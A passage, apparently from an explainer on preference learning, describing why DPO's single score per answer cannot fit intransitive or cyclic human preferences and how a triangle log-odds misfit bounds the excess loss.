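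A larger model wouldn't solve every such problem, because DPO gives each answer a single score, and the preferences may not fit any set of scores. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 90%, no scores can match all three percentages, even though the majority preferences consistently rank A above B and B above C. Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by adding up the log-odds of the preferences around each triangle of answers. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when suitable scores exist. They prove that, under some conditions, the misfit sets a lower limit on the excess loss, however large the model is.

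The problem is worst when preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier search-engine example with majorities of two thirds. By symmetry, the DPO loss is lowest when all three answers have the same score, which predicts preferences no better than a coin flip. Any strict ranking would agree with people 56% of the time, and a predictor that judged each pair separately would agree 67% of the time.
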